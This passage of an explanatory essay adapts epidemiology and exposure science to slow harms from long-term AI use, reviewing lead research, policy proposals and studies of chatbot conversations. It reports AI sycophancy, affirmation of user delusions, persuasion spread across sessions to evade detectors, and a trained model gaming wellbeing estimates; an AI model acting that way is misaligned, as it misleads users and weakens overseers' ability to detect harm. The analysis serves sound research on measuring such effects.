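# Measuring chronic low-level harm from long-term AI use with the methods of exposure science

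## Small harms that add up, and how epidemiology studies them

Chronic low-level harm is damage that builds up from many small events, none of which would count as an injury on its own. Living beside a noisy road can cause it, and so can drinking water from old lead pipes. Epidemiologists, who study how illness and its causes vary across populations, can detect such harm even when no doctor could find it in a single patient. Exposure science is a related field that measures how much of a substance or influence reaches people. Some researchers now propose to study AI systems with the same tools.

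The reason is mostly the scale of use. By mid-2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, each week, and people were sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 messages per weekly user per week, or 1,300 a year.

Suppose that 2% of the replies one such user gets contain a small error she does not catch, 5% praise her work more than it deserves, and 1% push her towards a product or opinion for no good reason (these rates are invented). Over the year she receives 26 errors, 65 instances of excessive praise and 13 nudges, or about two small faults a week. She also receives nearly 1,200 replies with nothing wrong with them, many of them useful. Is she better off, worse off or about the same after the year?

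Incident reports would not help to answer this, because people file them when they notice a problem, trace it to the AI system and think it worth reporting. An over-kind comment on a cover letter meets none of these conditions. Tests of single replies come closer. A tester gives the model a few thousand prompts, grades each answer and calculates an event rate, the share of replies that contain a given fault. But these tests don't follow a person, so grading more replies would not show whether 65 flattering ones make someone a worse judge of her own work over the year.

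### Acute and chronic, rare and widespread

Acute harm follows soon after a single exposure, as when someone drinks bleach. Chronic harm comes from exposure that continues or recurs for months or years. Either kind can be severe in a few people or slight in many. For example, years of asbestos dust give a minority of workers a fatal cancer, while years of traffic noise make a great many people lose a little sleep. Rare severe harm tends to be noticed because each case is shocking. When many people are each harmed slightly, no single case is recognisable, so researchers have to look for the harm.

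Ten terms recur in that search.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contact between a person and something that may affect them | A child breathes the exhaust of a car that runs on leaded petrol |
| Dose | The amount of exposure a person receives, once researchers have chosen a unit | Twenty cigarettes a day |
| Cumulative exposure | Exposure added up over time, with or without less weight on older events | One pack a day for twenty years makes twenty "pack-years" |
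| Latency | The delay between exposure and a detectable effect | Cancers from asbestos usually appear decades after the first contact |
| Threshold | A dose below which no effect occurs | Quiet speech does not damage hearing, however many hours of it a person hears |
| Dose-response curve | How the outcome changes as the dose rises | A driver's reactions slow further with each drink |
| Cohort | A group of people whom researchers follow over time, recording exposure before the outcome | Researchers note what 10,000 nurses eat, then wait to see who has a heart attack |
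| Confounder | A factor that influences both exposure and outcome and so can create or hide an association | Poverty puts children in houses with old lead paint and also in worse schools |
| Reverse causation | The outcome drives the exposure | Lonely people turn to chatbots, so chatbot users are lonelier even if chatbots change nothing |
| Relative risk | The risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people | If 6 in 100 exposed people fall ill and 3 in 100 others do, the relative risk is 2 |

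### Lead and children's IQ

Physicians have recognised severe lead poisoning for nearly two thousand years (Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger, 2024, *Lead Poisoning*). Blood lead above about 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) can cause seizures, brain damage and death. At the height of the American epidemic, hospitals admitted hundreds of children with lead-induced brain disease every summer, and one in four died.

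The dispute was only about smaller amounts of lead. When US officials met in 1925 to decide whether petrol companies could add lead to fuel, Robert Kehoe, chief medical officer of the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the real issue was "whether a certain concentration of lead is dangerous". His argument assumed a threshold below which lead is safe, and regulators spent much of the century lowering that threshold. Before 1970 they treated a blood lead level of 60 µg/dL as the start of undue exposure. They cut the figure to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it knew of no safe level in children, and since 2021 it has used 3.5 µg/dL as its level of concern.

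Those cuts depended on being able to measure lead exposure in children who looked well. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues did this by measuring lead in dentin, the inner layer of teeth, where it is stored. None of the children had clinical signs of poisoning, but those with more lead in their dentin did worse on psychological tests, and their teachers rated them as more distractible and impulsive. Most later studies have used blood, which is easier to sample but a less direct measure of the dose, because only about 1% of the lead in a body circulates in the blood, and that lead is a mixture of what the person has just absorbed and what the skeleton is releasing from years before.

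*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005), the model study for low doses, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven cohorts in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Local teams had sampled the children's blood repeatedly from infancy and tested their IQ, mostly between the ages of about five and seven. From the blood samples, the researchers computed four measures of dose: the level nearest to the IQ test, the highest level recorded, the average over the child's life, and the average between 6 and 24 months. They had agreed beforehand to use the measure that best accounted for the differences in IQ, which was the level nearest to the test.

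Confounding by differences between families accounted for about two-fifths of the raw association between blood lead and IQ. Among children at the same site, IQ was 4.66 points lower for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead. After the researchers adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how stimulating the home was, the difference was 2.70 points.

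The remaining association was steepest at the lowest blood lead levels. In the figures as first published, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL went with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, a rise from 10 to 20 with a further 1.9, and a rise from 20 to 30 with a further 1.1. The loss slows because the model uses the logarithm of blood lead, so in this model every doubling goes with the same loss of about 1.9 points (2.70 × ln 2), whether from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 10 to 20. Lanphear and colleagues saw no sign of a threshold. However, only 103 of the children had never been recorded at 7.5 µg/dL or more, and 69 of those lived in Rochester, New York, so the slope at the very lowest doses depends heavily on one city. The overall slope stayed between −2.36 and −2.94 when cohorts were left out one at a time, which is reassuring about the curve as a whole but less so about its lowest part.

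In a 2019 *Erratum*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues reported two mistakes in the analysis. They had used the wrong IQ score for the Boston children (performance IQ, which is one part of the full scale), and they had added 1 instead of subtracting it when converting some of the Boston blood measurements, which made those values 2 µg/dL too high. The US Environmental Protection Agency and other investigators had already concluded that the errors had only minor effects on the estimates and did not change the scientific conclusions. When the team reran the analysis with corrected data, the blood level nearest to the IQ test and the early-childhood average fitted about equally well, so the rule agreed beforehand no longer gave a clear choice between them. The team kept the level nearest to the test because its estimate was more precise.

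Ernhart (2006), whose own data were in the pool, had already criticized that choice in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, suggesting that the measurement taken closest to the IQ test might have the strongest link to IQ because of other circumstances in the child's life at the time, which the analysis had not controlled well. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that they had fixed the rule in advance to limit the number of comparisons. That answers any charge that they chose the measure to get a particular result, but it does not really answer Ernhart's objection, since a rule that selects the strongest association will also tend to select the one with the most leftover confounding. The better defence is that all four measures linked higher lead exposure to lower IQ, with estimated losses between 4.4 and 7.1 points from the low end to the high end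 of the children's exposure.

Newer data from a much larger group also show no visible threshold. Wehby (2025), in *Early-Life Low Lead Levels and Academic Achievement in Childhood and Adolescence*, linked the birth certificates, early blood tests and school scores of up to 305,256 children born in Iowa. Below 3.5 µg/dL, each extra microgram per decilitre was associated with a drop of 0.47 percentile ranks in mathematics and 0.38 in reading. At 3.5 and above, the drops were 0.52 and 0.56. The curve looks close to a straight line, without the steep start of the pooled analysis, although the outcome differs and birth certificates do not record a mother's IQ. The evidence that small doses matter seems stronger than the evidence for any exact shape of the curve.

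None of these studies are experiments, and Lanphear and colleagues say that an observational design limits what they can infer about causes. For evidence of causation, they rely on the agreement among many human studies and on experiments with rodents and monkeys, in which researchers set the dose.

Even a good doctor could not have spotted the loss in one child. If a boy scores 98 but would have scored 102 without the lead, the doctor sees only the 98, and a four-point loss from lead looks the same as one from any other cause. Within each cohort, the standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of IQ was between 11 and 16 points, so a four-point loss is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between children. Lead accounts for perhaps 1 to 4% of the variation in cognitive ability, while social and parenting factors account for 40% or more.

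Averages over many children avoid this problem, because individual differences cancel out as the group grows. If scores have an SD of 15, the difference between the means of two groups of *n* children has a standard error of 15 × √(2/*n*). With 100 children in each group, the standard error is 2.1 points, and a true gap of four points is barely distinguishable from chance. With 600 in each, it is about 0.9 points, and the same gap is clear. For a smaller difference of 0.1 SD, a study needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

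### Rose's argument about populations

The burden of a harm on a population depends on both the size of the effect and the number of people it reaches, so a loss of four points, or of 0.1 SD on any measure, can matter if it is widespread. Bellinger (2012), in *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals*, complains that critics who dismiss such effects as clinically insignificant have failed to separate the risk to an individual from the risk to a population.

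The distinction between why one person falls ill and why one population has more illness than another goes back to Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist of heart disease. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) restates his argument that these questions have different answers. If everyone in a town eats too much salt, salt will not explain why one resident has a stroke and the neighbour does not, but it may explain why the town has more strokes than the next town. Rose also pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, which draws on the Global Burden of Disease study, finds this pattern in heart disease, stroke and several other leading causes of illness.

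Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, tested the idea on samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. They compared each population's average with the share of its people beyond a cutoff. The correlation was highest for alcohol (0.97), followed by body mass index (0.94), blood pressure (0.85) and salt (0.78). Populations that drink more on average have more heavy drinkers. Because the study compared countries at one time, it does not prove that lowering the average in one country would reduce its share of heavy drinkers, but it makes this more plausible.

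Suppose scores for depressive symptoms follow a normal distribution, and psychiatrists count the top 5% as cases. The cutoff is then 1.645 SD above the mean. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, the cutoff is only 1.545 SD above the new mean, and about 6.1% of people fall beyond it. That is a 22% increase in cases, or about 11,000 more in a population of a million, from a change that hardly anyone would notice in themselves. Improving everyone's score by 0.1 SD would instead cut the share from 5% to about 4.1%. For lead, a uniform loss of 3.9 IQ points (with an SD of 15) would raise the share of children with IQs below 70 from 2.3% to 4.1%.

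Counting cases this way is slightly artificial, because the extra 11,000 people moved only from just below the cutoff to just above it, and each changed by the same 0.1 SD as everyone else. Counting cases also misses harm to people below the cutoff. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, which applies Rose's reasoning to psychiatry, cites his estimate that as much as three-quarters of the social disability linked to depression may fall on people whose scores are too low to count as cases.

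### What the calculation assumes

The 22% holds only if the shift is causal, lasting and uniform.

If a confounder or reverse causation produces the association, removing the exposure will change nothing, and the extra cases were never due to it. Duration matters because a dip in mood that is gone by the next morning adds very little to the number of people who are depressed at any given time, however many people have such dips. In the case of lead, at least part of the damage seems to stay. Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger describe a randomised trial in 780 children with blood levels between 20 and 44 µg/dL, in which a drug that binds lead and removes it from the body did not improve cognitive scores. (A sceptic could read the same result as a hint that lead had not caused the deficit, or that the treatment came too late or removed too little.)

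The assumption most likely to fail is that the effect is uniform. Razak and colleagues found, in surveys of women from 59 low- and middle-income countries, that even the distribution of body height changes shape as its mean moves. There is no obvious reason to expect AI use to affect everyone equally, because people use these systems so differently. The table below starts from the same bell curve, with 5% above the cutoff, and spreads the change across people in different ways.

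| Who changes, and by how much | Change in the mean | Share above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets worse by 0.1 SD | 0.1 SD | 6.1% |
| A random tenth get worse by 1 SD | 0.1 SD | 7.1% |
| A tenth, all from the healthier half, get worse by 1 SD | 0.1 SD | 5.0% |
| The 5% who are already cases get worse by 2 SD | 0.1 SD | 5.0% |
| A random half get worse by 0.3 SD, the other half better by 0.3 SD | none | 5.8% |

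A study that reported only the average difference would give the same result for the first four rows, and it would find no effect in the last row, where some people had gained and others had lost. The right response also differs between rows. Rose's case for acting on the whole population is strong in the first row. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of anti-smoking strategies, notes that concentrating on the people at high risk can be more efficient when a minority carries most of the harm, as in the second and fourth rows. To identify those people, researchers have to record exposure and outcome for each person and enrol enough heavy or vulnerable users to analyse them separately.

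## Proposals to treat AI use as an exposure

A handful of recent papers and essays apply the reasoning of exposure science to AI systems. They offer frameworks and hypotheses, but none reports a finding that ordinary AI use harms people over the years, and most acknowledge this. They are useful because they propose what researchers should count, whom they should compare, and in some cases which results would make the worry less credible.

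### Ambient and personal exposure

Most experiments on how AI affects people set one task and measure the result soon afterwards. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares this to studying diet by serving a single meal in a laboratory, which may reveal a mechanism but shows little about the effect of eating the same way for ten years. The paper calls for researchers to follow whole populations instead, and borrows a distinction from air pollution research to make that possible.

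Ambient pollution is the concentration of a pollutant in shared air. Personal exposure is what one person breathes in, which depends on where she lives, how she travels and what she does all day. Similarly, ambient AI exposure comes from systems that rank search results, fill news feeds, decide insurance claims or set the order in which a hospital sees its patients. A man who has never opened a chatbot may still wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked his case as less urgent. Personal AI exposure is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash.

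A study comparing chatbot users with non-users compares two groups that both have ambient exposure to AI. If that exposure affects both groups equally, the comparison can detect only the effect of personal use, not a change that has already reached everybody.

The two kinds of exposure also call for different research methods. Ambient exposure tends to change for many people at once, when a platform alters its safety filters or a government passes a law, so researchers can compare outcomes before and after the change or between places with different rules. Personal exposure varies between individuals, so researchers need to measure it for each person. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds overlap, as when someone chooses to scroll through health videos that an algorithm has selected.

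### Four causal roles and eight dimensions

Exposure is only one of four roles that AI can play in a study, according to Parikh and colleagues. An analyst who confuses these roles will get the wrong answer.

AI is the exposure when researchers ask whether a teenager's daily conversations with a companion chatbot affect her risk of depression. The paper sketches a twelve-month cohort study to answer this question. AI is a confounder when researchers study social media and depression without accounting for the recommendation algorithm, which may influence both what a teenager sees and how she feels. It is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, if higher income buys better AI tools, which provide better health information and so lead to better decisions. An analyst who adjusted for AI use in that case would remove part of the effect she wanted to measure. AI is an effect modifier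 if it changes the strength of another relationship. For example, good diagnostic software might weaken the link between a doctor's inexperience and the accuracy of her diagnoses. The paper presents the mediator and modifier roles as conjectures that still need direct evidence.

Where AI is the exposure, hours of use would describe it badly. One person may spend an hour a day having a chatbot check his code while another spends the hour telling it about her divorce. Parikh and colleagues therefore propose five dimensions for the individual:

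- access, meaning connectivity, devices and technical ability
- tool portfolio, or which systems the person uses and through which channels
- intensity, which covers frequency, duration and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose, such as work, health or emotional support
- dependency, or how far the person relies on the system

They add three institutional dimensions: the regulatory environment, the platform's own governance (such as its safety filters and data retention), and the properties of the model, including its training data, its biases and how often the company updates it. Two chatbots with identical interfaces may differ on all three.

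Dependency may be a result of exposure as well as a part of it. If researchers include dependency in the dose and find that the dose predicts loneliness or lost skill, they will not know whether AI use led to the problem or whether they had counted an early symptom of it as exposure. Recording dependency separately and tracking when it appears would be safer.

Parikh and colleagues say that they use the methods of pollution research "not to imply that AI is inherently toxic". AI can help a patient understand a diagnosis or bring mental health support to someone who has none, and they count exclusion from such help as a possible harm. They also expect that the dose-response curve may change direction, with benefits at moderate use and harms at the extremes. For example, if non-users score 50 on a wellbeing scale, moderate users 53 and heavy users 50, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced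 groups of equal size will be flat, which could be misread as evidence that AI use makes no difference.

No such curve exists yet. According to the paper, published in April 2026, no known nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes. The paper's own survey figures show only who uses AI and for what. Companies hold the detailed records of use. The paper calls for laws requiring them to share data with researchers, and for exposure registries modelled on the networks that track drug side effects.

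### AI as a "mental contaminant"

In *The silent accumulation* (2026), a "Hypothesis and Theory" article, Vladimír Šucha of the European University Institute describes AI as a "mental contaminant" and compares its effects with those of lead and pesticides. He is mainly concerned with systems that few people think of as dangerous, such as recommendation feeds, predictive text and assistants that gradually take over a skill. He suspects that using many of them for years may change how people pay attention, handle emotions and make decisions.

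Šucha describes exposure by its frequency, duration, intensity, diversity of systems and developmental timing (the age at which it happens). He uses "intensity" to mean how actively a system shapes the user's thinking, for instance by personalising what it shows. Parikh and colleagues use the same word to mean how much a person uses AI.

Diversity matters to him because the effects of several systems might combine in more than one way. In his additive model, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects. In his synergistic model, the systems amplify one another's effects. In his threshold model, an effect appears only when the number of systems reaches a certain level. The invented numbers below show how many points a person would lose on an attention test. In the additive model, the person loses one point for each system. The synergistic model adds a further half-point loss for every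 pair of systems. In the threshold model, the person loses nothing until the fourth system, which brings a loss of five points.

| AI systems in daily use | Additive | Synergistic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Three | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Four | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Testing each system on its own could not distinguish the first two models, and under the third, every system would appear harmless. Giving up one of four systems would restore 1 point under the first model, 2.5 under the second and 5 under the third. Comparing non-users with people who use all four wouldn't distinguish the models either, because nobody knows in advance how large the loss should be. Researchers would need people who use two or three systems. A system that improves attention could be included in the same sum with the opposite sign.

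Early in the article, Šucha says that cumulative effects exceed the sum of individual exposures, and that this is as true of technology as of chemicals. But later he treats synergy as only one of three possibilities to test, which is easier to defend.

He then proposes five pathways by which harm might build up, and for each one he names findings that would weaken his hypothesis.

| Pathway | Evidence he cites | What would weaken the hypothesis |
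|---|---|---|
| Attention erosion | Mostly correlational links, often small, between attention and media multitasking or smartphone habits | Long-term studies find no change beyond pre-existing traits, groups with different exposure do not differ, or the changes fully reverse |
| Emotional dependency | Small associations between digital technology and adolescents' wellbeing, and early signs of reliance on AI companions | Heavy users' ability to regulate emotion does not decline, or earlier differences between people explain the decline |
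| Altered social connection | Studies linking algorithmic personalisation to how connected people feel | Empathy does not decline with more AI-mediated contact, once researchers account for total social contact |
| Decision-making dependency | Poorer spatial memory among people who use GPS, and a weaker sense of control when machines automate a task | People who delegate heavily in some areas decide as well as before in others |
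| Identity fragmentation | Correlations between social media use and distress about identity | Coherence of identity shows no association with exposure to personalisation |

Very little of this evidence concerns chatbots. Most of it comes from phones, social media and satellite navigation, and Šucha says he is extrapolating from them. He considers decision-making dependency the best-supported pathway. His hypothesis is that people who delegate many decisions become less able to decide in general, including in areas where they never used AI. The GPS studies suggest that people who rely on GPS get worse at navigating, but worse spatial memory is not much evidence of a general decline in decision-making.

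The last column is also one-sided, because every entry describes an absence of harm rather than an improvement. His proposed measurements are less one-sided. They include a standard test of sustained attention and a questionnaire about difficulties in regulating emotion, and results on both can improve or worsen.

### From hypothesis to regulation

Šucha proposes that developers carry out cumulative impact assessments. A developer would map the other AI systems its users already deal with, model how use is likely to develop over time, and check whether its own product might push a population past a critical level of exposure. For systems that keep adapting after release, he wants limits on how far their settings may vary, records open to auditors, and automatic reviews when effects approach a set limit. He wants governments to add his tests of attention and emotion to existing surveys such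 as the PISA school assessments. He also wants economists to put a price on attention, trust and independent judgement, as ecologists did for natural ecosystems in 1997. He guesses that these are worth several percentage points of global GDP but gives no calculation.

Researchers would spend the first three years of his timetable testing whether cumulative exposure predicts differences in thinking and social life. Finding no association would weaken the case for heavy regulation. Yet he also writes that "we cannot wait for longitudinal studies", because companies release AI systems faster than researchers can follow their users. In the meantime, he suggests simulating artificial populations over, say, a decade.

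This is the weakest of his proposals. A simulation can show what follows if an hour of algorithmic feeds lowers attention by a certain amount, but the modeller has to supply that amount, and if they assume a decline, the simulation will show one. Šucha says that such models need checking against real outcomes. For slow effects, this would require the long studies he hoped to avoid waiting for.

### Does the EU assess AI systems one by one?

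Šucha argues that new rules are needed partly because regulators assess AI systems individually, as early environmental regulators assessed chemicals, and so overlook the systems' combined effects. His main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems and practices into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal or no risk.

The Act's text supports his main point. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce its risks. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information about it. A provider cannot redesign a competitor's feed, and the article does not require anyone to add up one person's exposure to ten different systems.

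The complaint has exceptions. Article 72 requires providers' monitoring of high-risk systems after release to include, "where relevant", an analysis of how those systems interact with other AI systems, and Recital 155 extends this to other devices and software. Providers don't yet know how detailed the analysis must be, since the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans. Recital 29, which explains the ban on manipulative and exploitative AI, is a stronger exception because it expressly includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". But the ban applies only when the harm is significant and the system manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability, so it doesn't cover an honest writing assistant that leaves its users out of practice. The monitoring duty doesn't cover the assistant either, because it is not high-risk.

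The procedure for revising the Act's lists makes slow harm even harder to catch. To add a use to the high-risk list, officials must show that it poses a risk at least equal to those already on it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first annual review of whether the lists need changing. The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from the public and interested groups, and analysed 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on media reports. It concluded that most self-help chatbots fit none of the high-risk categories, and it marked AI companions and addictive design for further monitoring. It also concluded that AI systems for independent learning did not warrant a high-risk label in most cases, partly because it had found no incidents. The lack of incidents is reasonable evidence against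 sudden harm, but not against slow harm, which incident reports miss.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes the same complaint in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026). "A single recommendation is not harmful", it says, but a million that all push towards the same behaviour may be. It notes that EU chemicals law once dealt with substances separately and later moved to a broader system for repeated exposure to many of them. It also discusses the Digital Services Act, the law that comes closest to a population-level approach. The Act requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including serious effects on mental wellbeing. However, each platform assesses only its own service, and the Act sets no level at which the slow effects of lawful content require action.

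Kommerskollegium has less support for its claim that the existence of such effects is no longer in question. It relies largely on social media experiments, including one on political mobilisation with 61 million people. These show that a small push can influence many people at once. Whether small pushes build up in one person over several years is a separate question, though the word "cumulative" tends to blur the two.

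### Harms visible only across sessions

Regulators look at one system at a time, and the companies that build chatbots mostly test them one conversation at a time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Google, argue in *Long-term Measurements* that this hides a class of risks. In their example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a worsening illness. The amount of text is similar, so a count of messages without their dates would not distinguish the two cases.

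They list ten such effects and explain why each one is long-term. Skills fade through lack of practice, so the loss does not occur in any single session. A chatbot can spread persuasion so thinly over many sessions that a detector built for single conversations misses it. A model may respond safely to a user's delusions in a short exchange but begin to affirm them after a long history with that user.

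Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat a model as an intervention and measure its effects on the people who use it, instead of giving the model personality tests. They compare three methods. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different versions of a chatbot, which is the best way to isolate a cause. But participants drop out, they may behave differently because they know they are being observed, and trials usually last only weeks. Field studies use records of ordinary behaviour from far more people, but they are open to confounding, and companies own most of the records. Simulations, in which a language model plays the user, expose nobody to harm and can run for as many sessions as researchers like. Over long periods, however, the simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour or stereotypes, and they cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the model's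 training data. This last limitation is a serious problem for Šucha's plan, because an early warning system should detect unfamiliar harms.

The team would also build long-term measures into training, so that developers reward a model for good effects on users over months as well as for pleasing replies. This would require a program to estimate a user's wellbeing or skill from what she writes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak, and that a person who does not mention distress may still feel it. A model trained on them might learn to make its users sound well, whether or not they are. It seems wiser to use these measures first in research, alongside questionnaires and tests, and to put them into training only if they match users' actual outcomes.

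### The "forever chemicals" argument

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* uses the history of PFAS to discuss how regulators and companies should decide what to do while measurements are poor. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and eventually human blood. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

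The essay is most persuasive as an argument about evidence and power, which does not depend on AI being a kind of poison. A useful product spreads before anyone has studied its slow effects. The company that sells it has the best data and the strongest reason to keep them private. If slow harm does occur, no victim can prove that the product caused it, and the lack of proof becomes a reason to do nothing. By the time outsiders have good measurements, the product is everywhere and hard to remove. The argument requires only slow effects, private data and rapid adoption, and the last two are already present.

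The essay adds that regulators without data on low doses must make assumptions about them, and that different assumptions can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. Radiation regulators have long assumed that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. In 2025 a US executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption, though according to the essay no new epidemiological data had prompted the order. A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, known as the Red Book, had tried to guard against this by separating the work of scientists, who would estimate the risk and state how sure they were, from that of policymakers, who would then decide openly how much risk to accept.

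The separation would suit AI well, but the default would not transfer easily. High doses of radiation are known to cause cancer, so regulators at least know in which direction to extrapolate. AI has no agreed harm at high doses to extrapolate from, and a low dose might do good. The comparison with DuPont is also incomplete, because the essay describes internal evidence of harm from PFAS but no equivalent evidence for the slow effects of AI. Its author also concedes that models change constantly while the physics of radiation does not, and that limits on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression.

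### Where the authors disagree

The safest dose of a contaminant is none. Šucha mentions AI's potential benefits, but all five of his hypotheses predict damage. Parikh and colleagues treat AI as a determinant of health, like diet or income, which can help or harm, and on their view a person with no access may be worse off than a moderate user. Evidence could settle this disagreement, at least for a given outcome and group of people. The contaminant model fits if outcomes are best among non-users and worsen steadily as use increases, but not if they are best at some intermediate level of use. A study can distinguish these patterns only if it includes non-users and separates moderate users from heavy ones. For now the neutral term is better because it doesn't presuppose either answer.

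The proposals also differ on whether to act before the evidence arrives. Šucha and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* both argue that waiting would repeat the mistakes of environmental regulation. Parikh and colleagues put data and cohort studies first, although forcing companies to share data would itself be a considerable intervention. Kommerskollegium asks for official recognition of the risk and better use of existing law, but proposes no new legislation.

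Much of this dispute goes away when each measure is judged by the drawbacks it would have if the worry turned out to be wrong. Access to data and regular testing of attention or loneliness would be worth having either way, since they could also reveal benefits. A limit on cumulative exposure is harder to justify early because it could deprive people of something that helps them, and regulators would have to set a critical level before researchers have agreed on the unit.

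## From single errors and nudges to a measure of exposure

Researchers could measure AI exposure in minutes, messages, or events such as replies that flatter someone or confirm a false belief. Minutes and messages are easy to count, but they do not reflect what people use the system for. Event counts would reflect this, if researchers know how often each kind of event occurs in ordinary use.

### How often the events occur

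The largest count comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. No person read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233. A larger model then graded each of these from "none" to "severe" for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort what a user believes, values or does.

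Anthropic gives the rates for each grade in its summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the chatbot's view of right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
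| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The mild column is closest to the small events that might add up. A mild case might be a chatbot that leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected, or a user who asks whether to send a message now. At these rates, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have about 50 mild cases, or fewer if one conversation can count under two headings.

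The cases cluster in personal subjects. About 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, against 1.2% in business and finance and almost none in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. (These figures come from the chart in Anthropic's summary. Sharma and colleagues give about 8% for relationships in their text.)

This potential can exist without harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has it too, because she controls a patient's treatment and also shapes what the patient understands about it. To look for actual harm, they searched the same conversations for signs that someone had adopted a false belief, or had sent a message the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted action in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements.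 These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a break-up text a month later is unlikely to return to the chat and report it, and someone who believes in an imaginary plot does not know that anything is wrong.

User ratings don't fill this gap. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share dropped below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but it stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. A company that used ratings to look for harm would therefore miss the most common kind of severe harm.

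Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated to study the trend over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. In more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden increase. Different kinds of people may also have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot.

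The severe rates are the least certain part of the study. Sharma and colleagues checked the grading model against human labels on 50 conversations. It gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time, which is decent evidence about mild and moderate cases. But a grader that wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe would probably make no such mistake in a sample of 50, and its false positives would make up two-thirds of the severe reality-distortion cases. The study also missed some cases, because the small screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full grader rated moderate or severe.

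A more common event is sycophancy, agreeing with people or praising them more than the facts justify. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user had pushed back (18% against 9%). Requests for guidance made up roughly 6% of all conversations, so about one in every 185 conversations contained sycophantic guidance. The study did not look for flattery in other conversations, such as praise for a poem.

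Neither count includes plain factual errors. Sharma and colleagues' grading rules exclude wrong code and wrong calculations, and invented information was a rare source of reality distortion compared with agreement with the user. The nearest figure is the one in 60 for mild reality distortion, but that mixes uncorrected mistakes with flattery. Estimating how often everyday answers are wrong would require checking the answers to a random sample of real questions against a reliable source. A grader that reads only the chat cannot always tell a fluent mistake from a fact, and a test of hard exam questions doesn't measure the error rate for everyday ones.

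### A formula for cumulative exposure

An event rate describes a chatbot. To describe one person's cumulative exposure to one kind of event, researchers need four more quantities:

*E* = Σ (*n* × *r* × *a* × *s* × *w*)

The sum runs over every month, every domain of use (such as health or coding) and every model version.

- *n* is the number of conversations the person had in that domain, with that version, in that month.
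- *r* is the event rate for that domain and version.
- *a* is the share of events that the person acts on.
- *s* is the severity of an event.
- *w* is a weight that starts at 1 for a new event and falls as the event recedes into the past.

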